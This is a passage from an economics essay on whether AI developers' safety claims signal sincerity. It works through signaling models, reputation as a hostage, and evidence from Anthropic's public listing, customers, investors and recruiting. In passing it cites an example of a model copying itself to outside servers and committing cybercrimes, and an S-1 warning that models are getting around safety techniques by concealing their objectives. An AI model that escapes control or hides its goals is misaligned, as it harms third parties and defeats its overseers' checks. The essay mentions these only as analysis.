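| 15% | 3 | 4 in 5 | 5/6 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 in 2 | 2/3 |
| 25% | 5 | None | 1/2 |

In the first three rows the promise still proves insincerity, because no sincere developer makes it. By 25% nobody does.

When the chance of exposure is above 25%, the intuitive criterion can't rule out either type of developer as the one staying silent. At 30%, the promise costs an insincere developer 6. If everyone made it, an insincere developer would net 5 and a sincere one 2, and both could gain from silence if researchers took it as proof of sincerity. A stricter test, D1, attributes silence to the type that would gain from it under the wider range of researchers' reactions. A sincere developer gains if researchers are more than one-third confident that silent developers are sincere, while an insincere one gains only if they are more than five-sixths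 confident. Researchers applying D1 would therefore attribute silence to a sincere developer. Sincere developers would then drop the promise, and insincere ones would follow. There would be no reversal, even though the promise is still cheaper for the insincere developer (6 against 9).

### Partial reversal

A safety claim can count against the developer making it even if some sincere developers make it too. Suppose there are equal numbers of sincere and insincere developers, and 40% of the sincere ones and 80% of the insincere ones make the claim. There are then two insincere claimants for every sincere one, so the probability that a claimant is sincere is 1/3, down from the 1/2 the audience would have assumed before hearing the claim. The probability that a silent developer is sincere is 3/4.

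Such a pattern can arise when costs vary within each group. Suppose the cost of making the claim is spread evenly from 0 to 20 among sincere developers and from 0 to 10 among insincere ones. The claim brings an unconditional return of 10.5. The audience's confidence is worth 2 to a developer that makes the claim (a third of 6) and 4.5 to one that stays silent (three-quarters of 6). Making the claim therefore loses a developer 2.5 in confidence, which leaves a gain of 8 before the cost of the claim. Every developer whose cost is below 8 makes the claim, so 40% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones make it.

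This milder reversal does not need a large reward. With these costs, two-thirds of claimants can be insincere at any unconditional return between 1 and 14. Within that range, a larger return brings in more claimants of both kinds in the same proportion. Above 14, every insincere developer is already making the claim, so only sincere ones can join, and the chance that a claimant is sincere rises back toward 1/2. The milder reversal depends on the claim tending to cost sincere developers more, and it is hard to establish whether it does in reality.

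Ding models a closely related case, in which the hidden quality is a laboratory's technical progress rather than its sincerity. A laboratory finds verifiable evidence that its model is dangerous and decides whether to warn people who can put defenses in place. A rival may take the warning as a sign that the laboratory is ahead and speed up in response. That hurts an advanced laboratory more, because it has a lead to lose. In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of the laboratories with such evidence are advanced. Only 18% of the advanced ones issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others, so 60% of the laboratories that warn are advanced. All of the warnings are true, but they come disproportionately from the laboratories that have less to lose by giving them.

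Ding also shows how an outside reward can undermine an otherwise sound inference. If a laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of an accident, its willingness to warn despite the drawbacks shows that the warning reduces the risk by more than the rival's acceleration adds to it. This no longer follows if the laboratory also gains publicity or a subsidy. In the illustration, warnings still slightly reduce the chance of an accident when the reward is moderate, by 0.02 percentage points. With a reward almost twice as large, every warning makes the rival accelerate, and warnings raise the chance by 0.08 percentage points. These changes are small and the inputs are invented, but the reward makes the laboratory's motive harder to infer, much as payment does in Bénabou and Tirole's model.

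### Would a sincere developer do the work anyway?

In the reversed example, keeping its promise costs the sincere developer 9. But if the developer would have run the tests anyway, promising to run them adds little to its costs, which is why the claim cost it only 2 in the first worked example.

The objection is serious because only the added cost counts. With an unconditional return of 8, the reversal can hold only if the promise adds at least 2 to what a sincere developer would have spent anyway. If it adds less, the sincere developer makes more than 6 from the promise even when nobody believes it, which is more than it could ever make by staying silent. It then makes the promise too, and the outcome is pooling. A defender of the reversal argument has to find costs that come from making the promise rather than from being careful.

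A public safety commitment restricts a sincere developer more than an insincere one. Without a commitment, a careful developer can drop a test that turns out to be useless, or change its plans when a rival releases a stronger model. Once it has promised, it must either follow a rule it no longer believes in or break its word in public. Anthropic has been in this position. When it amended a core safety principle amid growing competition, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. An insincere developer faces the same criticism if it amends its promise openly, but it can also keep the promise on paper and quietly ignore it.

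If flexibility matters this much, sincere developers should make narrower and more conditional promises than insincere ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found similar caution in the documents for Anthropic's stock market listing. As Mowshowitz reads them, the company will go ahead with embedded outside evaluators on its own, but regards the rest of its proposal to slow down as something the whole industry must do together. A developer that expected to be held to its words would write this way, but so would one that didn't want to slow down, so the caution is weak evidence of whether a developer is sincere.

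The other added cost is legal exposure. A website called The State of AI argued that existential risk had been an unusually cheap subject for Anthropic until it had to describe the risk in a prospectus, where it can be liable for what it tells investors. Before the filing, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had wondered how the company's lawyers would handle such a warning. They were thorough. The section on risks ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, and Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called the contents the wildest risk factors in the history of such offerings. (Length alone is a poor measure of candor, since the next longest section in Mills's comparison, at 50,400 words, came from a quantum computing company.)

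Anthropic's candor did little to protect it from criticism. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that for all its length, the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. Mowshowitz thought it understated both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. So a company that publishes its risks at length does give its critics material, as Papakonstantinou and colleagues would expect.

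Legal exposure is nevertheless the weaker of the two replies. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its risks, and leaving out a serious one can itself lead to a lawsuit. More importantly, the law punishes misleading statements. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety. A company that made such a statement without having the commitment would have more to fear from a court than one that meant it. Where liability has real force, it therefore makes safety claims riskier for the insincere developer and works against a reversal. Disclosure puts the honest company at a disadvantage only where an admission can be used against it and a vague assurance can't, such as in a voluntary model card.

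Nobody has measured how large these costs are. A strict, open-ended promise probably limits a sincere developer's flexibility a good deal, but a general statement of concern probably does not. The reversal argument is therefore more plausible for ambitious promises about future conduct than for most safety branding.

### The brand as a hostage

The rewards of a safety reputation can also make safety claims more credible, because a developer can lose them. In the reversed example, an insincere developer that breaks its promise risks a single loss of 20. If exposure also ended a stream of income from its reputation, the developer would have more reason to keep its promise, and the more it earned from that reputation, the stronger that reason would be.

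Klein and Leffler (1981) give the classic version of this argument in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*. They consider a firm that promises high quality when customers can't check quality before buying and no court will enforce the promise. The firm can cheat once by selling a low-quality product at the high price, but all its customers find out by the next period and never pay that price again. The firm keeps its promise only if its future profits from honesty are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. If competition has driven the price down to cost, honesty brings no profit and the firm cheats. Customers therefore have to pay a premium over cost to keep the firm honest.

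Suppose a safety reputation brings a developer 8 a year, and the careful conduct the developer promises costs 3 a year. An honest developer then earns 5 a year, which at a discount rate of 10% is worth 5/0.10 = 50 today. A developer that only pretends earns the full 8, but each year it runs a risk *h* of being exposed and losing all later income. This risk acts like an addition to the discount rate, so pretending is worth 8/(0.10 + *h*). The two are equal when *h* is 0.06, so honesty is more profitable if the yearly risk of exposure is above 6%.

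Doubling the brand's yearly return to 16 would lower the required risk to about 2.3%. On this account, if a critic points out that a developer makes a lot of money from its reputation, that is a reason to trust the developer.

Some evidence suggests that investors and the company see the brand this way. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst described safety as central to Anthropic's brand and said a failure could damage business customers' trust. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's own list of risks includes harm to its chief executive's reputation.

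But only income that would stop after exposure can serve as a hostage. The 6% figure assumes that the developer would lose the whole 8. If half of it came from buyers who only want a document on file, the developer would keep 4 a year even after exposure, and honesty would pay only if the yearly risk were at least 30%. If 3 or less depended on its reputation, no risk of exposure would make honesty pay, because careful conduct would cost at least as much as the income it protected. In the reversed example, the developer would keep all 8 after exposure, so there is no hostage. Both arguments are valid, but the hostage argument applies to income that exposure would end, and the reversal argument applies to income that would continue regardless.

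Klein and Leffler also assume that every customer learns of the cheating by the next purchase. They note that the premium has to be higher if news spreads poorly, customers forget, or new customers who don't know about the cheating keep arriving. Carelessness at an AI developer is harder to detect than a bad product, and no one knows whether it has even a 6% chance of being exposed each year.

The required risk also rises when care becomes more expensive, reaching 30% if careful conduct costs 6 a year instead of 3. A developer that expects the race to be decided within a few years will give little weight to income after that, which has the same effect as a high discount rate. At a discount rate of 30%, with the original costs, the required risk is 18%. The brand therefore restrains a developer least when shortcuts are most tempting. Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing suggests that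 this short horizon is a real concern. On his reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and it says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Even when the risk of losing a price premium keeps a developer honest, its honesty doesn't show that it is sincere. Klein and Leffler assume managers who place no value on honesty as such, and the premium keeps them honest anyway. That may be enough for a customer who wants a well-tested product this year, but nobody can learn from the developer's good behavior what it would do if safety stopped being profitable.

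### When a claim costs sincere developers less only up to a point

In the cases so far, the claim has always been cheaper for one kind of developer. But a sincere developer might find a modest commitment cheaper than an insincere one would, and an extreme commitment more expensive. *Signaling Under Double-Crossing Preferences* (Chen, Ishida and Suen, 2022) studies what happens when the advantage reverses in this way.

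Chen and colleagues measure the cost of a signal by how much extra reputation a sender would need to make up for signaling a little more. In Spence's model, better types always need less. If we draw, for each type, a curve through the combinations of signal strength and reputation it finds equally good, any two types' curves cross only once in his model. Chen and colleagues let them cross twice, so the better type needs less extra reputation than the worse type at low signal levels but more at high ones.

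One of their examples shows how easily this can happen. A person's ability is between 0.1 and 0.5, and is also that person's chance of passing a test. Anyone who passes gets promoted and no longer needs a reputation. At signal level *s*, the marginal cost of signaling is 10 + *s* for the least able person and 2 + *s* for the most able. But the least able person has a 90% chance of failing and needing the reputation, while the most able has only a 50% chance. Dividing each cost by that chance gives (10 + *s*)/0.9 and (2 + *s*)/0.5. At *s* = 0 these are about 11 and 4, so the adjusted cost is much lower for the most able person. At *s* = 8 both are 20. Above that level, the adjusted cost is higher for the most able person, because the test is more likely to reveal their ability and leave them with no need for the reputation.

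The types can't all be separated if doing so would require signals beyond the point where the advantage switches. The lower types still reveal themselves by choosing different signal levels. The higher types pool, typically in pairs where a very high type and a middling one send the same strong signal, so an observer can't tell which of the two sent it. In some cases the very best types choose a weaker signal than the middling ones, which is called countersignaling. Chen and colleagues mention the example of successful entrepreneurs who don't bother to finish college.

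Larger rewards make this worse. In Spence's model with a full range of signals available, a higher reward makes everyone signal more, but the types remain distinguishable. With double crossing, a higher reward gives lower types more reason to imitate higher types, which pushes the higher types toward levels where signaling is hard for them. Fewer types separate, and when the reward is large enough everyone may choose the same signal. Chen and colleagues also give the example of a startup founder, who resembles an AI developer in that a good reputation helps to attract funding and talented staff. A better reputation helps middling founders most, because the best are likely to succeed without it and the worst are likely to fail even with it.

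For safety claims, the switch might come where a commitment becomes strict enough to take away a sincere developer's flexibility. Publishing test results would fall below that point, and an unconditional promise never to release a certain kind of model might lie above it. Audiences could then learn more from differences between modest commitments than from differences between extreme ones. The boldest commitment might come from a developer of middling sincerity, but not from the least sincere, because in this model the developers that make the same extreme commitment are all more sincere than those that can be told apart by their modest ones. The model also assumes that every developer bears the burden of the commitment it makes, so it fits commitments that outsiders can watch a developer carry out, but not promises that an insincere developer can break unseen.

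## Does a safety reputation win customers and investors?

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, which a company must submit to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (Barnes, 2026) describes the usual S-1 as part due-diligence exercise and part sales pitch. The Commission does not vouch for the contents, and Anthropic had to say so on the cover.

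According to Nolan, the filing lists as one risk that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protections in their contracts. This warning shows that managers think reputation might affect sales, but it doesn't show how many customers would leave or how much they would otherwise have spent.

Anthropic's leaders have been less guarded elsewhere. Amodei told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and building models that appeal to companies, because "businesses value trust and reliability". At a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, he also promised models that were safe, secure, reliable and less prone to making things up, CIO Dive reported. A customer might pay for the last three qualities without caring about catastrophic risk.

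### Other explanations for the sales

On the website for its share offering, Anthropic reported revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. It also reported that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months.

Safety branding is only one possible reason for Anthropic's lead. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the lead largely to the company's early focus on business customers. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so existing customers of either service can add them without finding a new supplier. Its models may also have been better at the work.

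The third quarter gives some evidence for this last explanation. Revenue grew by about 45% in three months, which was slow by Anthropic's standards, and prediction markets implied that the company lost about 4% of its value on the news. Mowshowitz blames a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with rivals', as users disliked several versions of Claude Opus while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. A reputation for safety usually takes longer than a quarter to change, so model quality is the more plausible explanation for the slowdown, though not a certain one, since prominent safety researchers also broke with the company in 2026. Reputation could still account for part of Anthropic's total sales if some buyers use it to choose between models they consider about equally good.

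Measuring how much a safety reputation affects sales would require offering buyers models of the same ability and price from developers with different safety records. Sales figures can't isolate this effect because Anthropic's customers get the model, the price and the reputation together.

Claims that safety itself wins contracts tend to come from people with a stake in the answer. Lightspeed, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, writes that companies that build trust into their core systems are closing the largest contracts faster. It compares AI safety to cybersecurity, a field in which it has backed companies for nearly two decades and says customers pay substantial premiums for the best protection. But companies buy cybersecurity to protect themselves. The comparison therefore supports the idea that customers will pay more for AI that won't damage their own business,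 but it is much weaker evidence that they will pay more for precautions that mainly benefit other people.

### What can customers check?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, distinguishes product accidents, which harm customers, from non-product accidents, which harm third parties. An AI coding agent would cause a product accident if it introduced a bug that shut down a customer's systems. Trout's example of a non-product accident is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it.

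Markets restrain sellers much better when the people harmed are customers. A customer who expects a product to cause damage will pay less for it, so a careless seller loses money even if no court intervenes. The victims of an escaped model may never have bought anything from its developer, so they can't respond by buying less. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, concludes that liability matters more for accidents that harm people other than customers, and that insurers can do the most good when those accidents are also catastrophic.

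Customers also have to be able to see how dangerous a product is. In the research Trout reviews, sellers' care tends to fall further below the efficient level when consumers can see less of a product's safety. A seller's reputation can make up for some of the missing information, but less so as competition increases.

A business can test a model's reliability on its own work by counting errors and comparing suppliers, and it can switch if the results get worse. Data security is harder to test, so many customers require a report under SOC 2, a standard by which an independent auditor examines how a supplier handles customer data. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recount that suppliers adopted the standard because large buyers began to insist on it, though no law required it.

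Customers have no comparable test for whether a developer would hold back a dangerous model. According to Nolan, Anthropic warns in the S-1 that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. A customer who sees only the finished product is less able to judge its alignment than the developer is. Customers also have less reason to pay for this kind of care, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the contract.

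Developers' sales material mixes reliability for customers with protection against catastrophe. In an information sheet, Anthropic tells businesses that its research on the safety and inner workings of models helps keep AI a reliable tool for them. Some research may well serve both purposes. For example, a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users could help a bank and also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. But a developer that cared only about the bank's business would have reason to do that research too. Cohere's *10 reasons businesses choose secure AI* (2025) makes a related pitch. It offers security and privacy to companies worried about what happens to their data, and it doesn't need to mention catastrophe to do so.

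If customers are paying for reliability, most of this income is an unconditional return. They would keep buying a model that works well even if they learned that its developer was indifferent to catastrophic risk. In the first worked example, an unconditional return began to attract insincere developers once it passed 3. Such a return also gives the developer little reason to keep its promises about catastrophic risk, because it would not lose these customers if it broke those promises.

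The way companies buy AI may have the same effect. The investment firm a16z found in a 2025 survey that innovation budgets paid for 7% of companies' spending on language models, down from a quarter a year earlier. Central IT departments and business units increasingly paid from their regular budgets. That spending usually goes through standard purchasing procedures, with questionnaires and required documents. A supplier can satisfy many of these requirements even if no one believes it is sincere.

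### When safety gets in the way

Some safety measures make a product worse for paying customers. A filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks will sometimes block a security engineer doing legitimate work. A developer can keep records of customers' conversations to check for misuse, but a law firm may not want its files kept. Mowshowitz lists data-retention issues with the Fable model, which Anthropic discusses in its S-1, among the company's difficulties in the third quarter.

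Measures like these reveal more about a developer than improvements in reliability do. A developer that wanted only sales would loosen a filter once it lost more business from annoyed customers than it gained from reassured ones. A developer that kept the filter after that point would need another reason, which might be sincerity or fear of lawsuits or regulators. But outsiders seldom know how many customers a filter has driven away. A sincere developer might also loosen a filter because it blocked harmless requests and prevented very little harm.

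### A model of what the market pays for

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety a profit-seeking developer would supply if its customers wanted it. Tsoy assumes that one developer provides a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot gave a traveler bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation would suffer.

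The developer first decides how much data to collect for safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency separately. Each agency may add its own safety training before they all compete for travelers. More safety data makes accidents less likely, but each additional unit helps less than the one before. The developer's data is less useful to any one agency than data the agency collects for its own purposes, but it helps all the agencies at once.

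In the basic model, the developer's reputation doesn't suffer when the chatbot makes a mistake. The developer still has a reason to invest in safety, because agencies will pay more for a model that causes them less trouble. So a developer can profit from safety work without safety branding.

But the developer doesn't collect the full value of that work. To put invented numbers into Tsoy's formulas, suppose that eight agencies pay flat subscription fees and that each still does some safety training itself. Each unit of data or work costs 1, and *n* units of the developer's safety data save each agency √*n* units of its own work. The developer and the agencies together gain 8√*n* − *n*, which is greatest when *n* is 16. If they have equal bargaining power, though, the developer gets only half of the savings, so its own gain is 4√*n* − *n*, which is greatest when *n* is 4. It therefore stops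 at a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry.

The agencies would all be better off if they jointly paid the developer to do more on safety, but each negotiates alone, so they never make the extra payment. The agencies themselves, however, tend to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's profits, because each hopes to win travelers from its rivals by having fewer accidents.

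Tsoy's result also suggests looking for evidence of sincerity in safety work beyond the profitable amount. In the example, a developer that cared only about money would still build up 4 units of safety data, so outsiders can't infer a developer's motives from its first 4 units. Any units above 4 cost the developer more than they bring in from customers. A developer might build up 10 because it was sincere, or because it expected the extra units to impress recruits or officials, but it would not do so for the fees. In practice, outsiders rarely know how much safety work would have been profitable anyway.

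Tsoy's model leaves out most of what makes safety branding a problem. The agencies know exactly how much safety work the developer has done, so the developer has nothing to signal. More safety training never makes the AI less useful, which rules out filters that block legitimate work. Tsoy considers only smaller, more frequent errors, not catastrophes. The developer's incentive to invest comes entirely from preventing damage to its customers, so the model gives no reason to expect the same incentive when the damage falls on other people.

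### The argument that care earns no premium

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that even ordinary responsible practice brings no premium. They rely on the economist George Akerlof's account of a "market for lemons", where a lemon is a bad used car.

Suppose a customer would pay 10 for a carefully made AI system and 4 for a careless one, and half of the systems on sale are of each kind. A customer who can't tell them apart will pay the average, 7. If the careful system costs 8 to supply, its maker loses money and either leaves the market or starts cutting corners. Soon only careless systems remain, and customers pay 4 for them, even though they would have paid 10 for a system that someone could prove was carefully made.

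Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey as evidence that the public doesn't distinguish good developers from bad. In the survey, 59% of Americans doubted that companies would act responsibly in building and using AI, as did 55% of experts in the field. But the question was about companies in general, so someone who trusts one developer and distrusts five others could honestly give the same answer.

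The argument is strongest where customers can't check anything. It is weaker for reliability, which they can test, and for data security, where auditors' reports already help suppliers win contracts. Papakonstantinou and colleagues themselves cite surveys in which companies that invested in responsible AI could adopt AI faster. That benefits companies using AI, but it doesn't necessarily let AI developers charge more. The paper's publisher, the Digital Trust Council, also has a reason to favor the argument, because it proposes independent certification as the remedy and customers would have less need of certificates if the market already rewarded care.

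The lack of a premium for care can be compatible with the complaint that developers profit from looking safe. In the example, the careful and careless makers both get 7, but the careless one would get only 4 if customers knew the truth, so it gains 3 from being mistaken for careful. "No premium for care" can therefore mean that customers pay nothing for safety claims, in which case an insincere developer can't increase its sales revenue by making them. It can also mean that customers pay every developer who makes the claim, in which case the insincere developer does very well. The lemons argument implies the second.

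### Holding back a model

Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased Anthropic model, found serious software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's presentation of the model as marketing. A developer that restricts a model gives up sales, so the restriction looks like a costly signal of the kind Spence described, but it can also be good advertising.

When a developer announces that a model is too dangerous for general release, it implies both that it is careful and that the model is extremely capable. A customer who dismisses the caution as a stunt may still believe the model is capable, particularly if it has found real vulnerabilities, and may want to buy whatever the developer sells next. The developer therefore benefits from publicity about the model's ability whether or not customers believe it is careful. It can also offer early access to selected organizations, which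 gives it influence with them and perhaps a contract later.

A developer that withholds a model may give up fewer sales than it appears to. If it is short of computing power, it couldn't have served every customer anyway. Such a shortage is at least plausible at Anthropic, since Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. If the developer already sells a slightly weaker model, many customers will keep using that one.

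None of this proves that the restriction was insincere, because a sincere developer would probably have made an announcement too. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the people who maintain that software need time to fix them before attackers get the same tool, and they won't hurry unless someone tells them why.

Restricting a model is better evidence that a developer is sincere about safety once a rival sells a model with the same abilities. Before then, the developer can wait without losing many customers. Afterwards, it loses business each week it waits, and the publicity from the restriction has faded. But holding the model back also does less good by then, because attackers can use the rival's. Even a sincere developer might therefore reasonably release its model just when continuing to restrict it would be the strongest evidence of sincerity.

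### Do investors pay for safety?

In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capitalists, cited by Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 73% expected companies that handle AI more responsibly to have better financial results. Only 27% thought their firm had expertise on the subject, and 14%, or about eight people, rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* reports that Reframe Venture, ImpactVC and Project Liberty Institute ran the survey as part of a wider project to engage investors on responsible AI. Investors who already cared about the subject may have been more willing to answer. The organizers concluded that venture capitalists were struggling to make responsible AI part of their decisions. *Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports that over 90% of respondents saw major opportunities in infrastructure for responsible AI, such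 as tools for assurance and governance. But investors who would back a company that sells safety tools may not accept a lower profit from a developer that uses them.

If investors believe that being careful is profitable but can't tell which developers are careful, they have to judge by appearances, which an insincere developer can also provide. The survey doesn't show whether investors invest on the basis of this belief, or how much.

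Safe Superintelligence comes closer to a test, because it had almost nothing to sell except its aim. It raised $1 billion in September 2024, less than three months after its launch. Its promise to protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure might have put off investors who wanted quick returns, but evidently enough investors accepted it. They were also backing Ilya Sutskever, one of the best-known researchers in the field, and a chance to own part of the first superintelligence. A famous researcher might have raised as much for the same plan without mentioning safety.

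Anthropic's stock market listing involved far more money. On November 17, 2026, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) listed 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 each. The next day, Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares to 980 million. Trading began on November 19. The banks managing the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion when Anthropic (2026) announced the closing on November 20. At $83 each, the shares sold for about $93.5 billion, of which roughly $2 billion went to selling shareholders.

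Investors clearly wanted the shares, but the company's revenue had also grown twelvefold in a year. Nobody can tell whether its safety reputation raised the price, because there is no otherwise identical company that never talked about safety to compare it with.

The share price is even harder to interpret because it also reflects what investors thought of Anthropic's legal structure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally elects most of the board, and the founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on other matters. Some investors may have paid more because they thought these arrangements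 would prevent a disaster. Others may have paid less because the arrangements let managers put safety ahead of profit, or because ordinary shareholders would have little power.

Anthropic's video for prospective shareholders hints at what kind of investors it expected. One of the video's eleven chapters is "Frontier and safety research", and the others include its products, its computing power, its financial model and three of its customers. If managers had expected shareholders to pay extra for sacrifices made for safety, they would have had good reason to emphasize those sacrifices in the S-1, but Mowshowitz reads it as playing them down. They may have believed that investors like a safe brand but don't want the company to take on the expense of being safe.

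Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, outsiders can see how the price moves when the company announces a safety measure and nothing else. In an early case, the shares rose 7% after it postponed its next training run, but rumors of a technical breakthrough make the cause of the rise unclear. In a case with no such rumors, investors might still buy after a pause without believing that the company is sincere. They might expect the pause to please customers or officials, or take it as a sign that the next model is very powerful.

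## Does a safety reputation help recruit and keep researchers?

Researchers who join an AI developer soon learn things that customers and investors can't, such as which tests get skipped when a deadline is close and whether anyone listens when the safety team objects. A safety reputation may help a developer recruit staff who work harder for less money, but those staff are also best placed to find out whether the developer deserves it.

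### Why a mission is worth money to an employer

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) studies organizations whose staff often believe in the mission, such as public bureaucracies and nonprofits. An employer that shares its employees' goals has less need to motivate them with money.

An example with invented numbers shows how much an employee's belief in the mission can be worth to an employer. A project succeeds with probability *e*, where *e* is the employee's effort, and the effort costs the employee *e*²/2. Success is worth 0.8 to the employer, which pays a bonus only if the project succeeds. An employee who cares only about money sets *e* equal to the bonus, and the employer does best with a bonus of 0.4. An employee who believes in the mission also gets satisfaction worth 0.4 from success, so *e* equals the bonus plus 0.4. The employer can cut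 the bonus to 0.2 and still get an effort of 0.6, up from 0.4.

| | Bonus | Chance of success | Employer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee cares only about money | 0.4 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Employee believes in the mission | 0.2 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Employee stops believing, same bonus | 0.2 | 20% | 0.12 |

The example also shows why someone might refuse a better-paid job. A rival with no mission would have to offer this believer a bonus of 0.6, three times the current one, to make moving worthwhile. The rival would then gain only 0.12, less than it could make by hiring someone who cares only about money.

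All of the extra gain disappears if the employee stops believing, so it is a belief-dependent return, unlike the developer's income from customers who only want a reliable model.

Besley and Ghatak also find that matching staff to a mission can entrench conservatism and resistance to change. But that resistance might be useful to outsiders who want a developer to keep its promises. Staff who joined because of a safety policy are likely to object when managers want to weaken it.

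### Experiments with ordinary workers

Several field experiments have measured how job seekers respond when an employer presents itself as socially responsible. Using data from more than 1,100 job seekers, Hedblom, Hickman and List found in *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* that advertising work as socially oriented brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% wage increase would have. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work. The message and higher pay reinforced each other, so an employer with a good mission may do best to advertise it and pay well.

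In experiments on online labor marketplaces, Burbano (2016) found that workers would accept less pay from an employer after reading about its social responsibility, and that the best performers were willing to give up the most pay. If AI researchers are similar, a safety reputation is especially valuable to frontier developers, which compete for a small number of exceptional people.

Research freedom, like a social mission, can lead people to accept lower pay. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers each biologist had received from different employers, so that differences in ability between biologists could not distort the result. Employers that let scientists publish their work tended to offer lower salaries. An AI researcher who accepts less money from a careful developer may therefore be doing so for the freedom to do interesting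 research.

The online workers could do little to check whether the employer was as responsible as it said. The experiments therefore measured how much an employer gained by claiming to be responsible, and an insincere employer could have sent the same message and attracted the same applicants.

A responsible image can also make staff behave worse. *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2017) studied more than 3,000 hired workers and found that introducing a social responsibility program led 20% more of them to shirk their main duty. It attributes this to moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2018) surveyed full-time American workers and found the opposite. They said they would be less willing to lie to a responsible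 employer because they would feel worse about it. It is unclear which effect would be stronger among AI researchers, who are much more closely tied to their employer than the workers in the first study were.

### Do AI researchers stay for the mission?

According to the 2025 *State of Talent Report* from the venture capital firm SignalFire, 80% of Anthropic's staff were still at the company two years after being hired, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were also eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

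These figures fit the idea that a safety reputation retains staff, but DeepMind kept staff almost as well without making safety so central to its public image. The eightfold ratio partly reflects Anthropic's growth, because a fast-growing company hires far more people from everywhere than it loses. According to Contrary Research, Amodei said in November 2024 that Anthropic's team had grown from about 300 to 950 in less than a year.

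Meta's attempt to recruit leading researchers for a new superintelligence laboratory in the summer of 2025 was closer to an experiment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, some without even agreeing to talk to its chief executive, and that Meta was trying to buy alignment with the mission, which could not be bought.

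Altman also said at first that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted, although several of its researchers later left for Meta. If staff at both companies refused enormous sums, a reputation for safety can't fully explain why. Both chief executives also had an interest in saying their staff were loyal.

Refusing Meta's money may also have made financial sense. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion to $965 billion in eight months. Ignoring dilution, an employee with $10 million of shares at the lower valuation had about $53 million at the higher one. Anyone who expected that growth would have had good reason to stay at Anthropic, whatever its mission.

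Researchers also choose employers for the colleagues they would work with. Longterm Wiki lists Jan Leike and Holden Karnofsky among Anthropic's notable hires. Leike had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligent AI before he resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Both companies could pay him very well, so his move is better evidence of the mission's appeal than most retention figures are. Other researchers may then have joined Anthropic mainly to work with him. A safety reputation would have helped recruit them only indirectly, and they might stay as long as he did, even if the company's policies changed.

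It is reasonable to think that a safety reputation helps developers recruit people who already worry about AI, but it is unclear how much it helps with everyone else. Settling the question would require following researchers who received similar offers of pay and shares from developers with different safety records, and nobody has published such a study.

Lower wages are probably a small part of the benefit of a safety reputation. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts Anthropic's revenue at $6.6 million per employee, only slightly below Nvidia's. If a researcher who would otherwise get $1 million a year took 10% less because of the mission, the company would save $100,000, or about 1.5% of its revenue per employee. Hiring a researcher whom no rival can tempt away may be worth far more.

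As in Bénabou and Tirole's model, though, high pay makes it harder to tell who joined because they care about safety. When a safety-focused developer was small and poor, joining it was evidence of that concern, but outsiders can infer much less from talented people wanting to work there now that its staff can become rich.

### Staff as an audience that sees inside

Like customers, recruits judge a developer mostly from the outside. After a year on the job, they may know whether the company ran the tests it promised. A developer's success at keeping well-informed safety staff is therefore better evidence of its sincerity than its success at recruiting, which is weak evidence.

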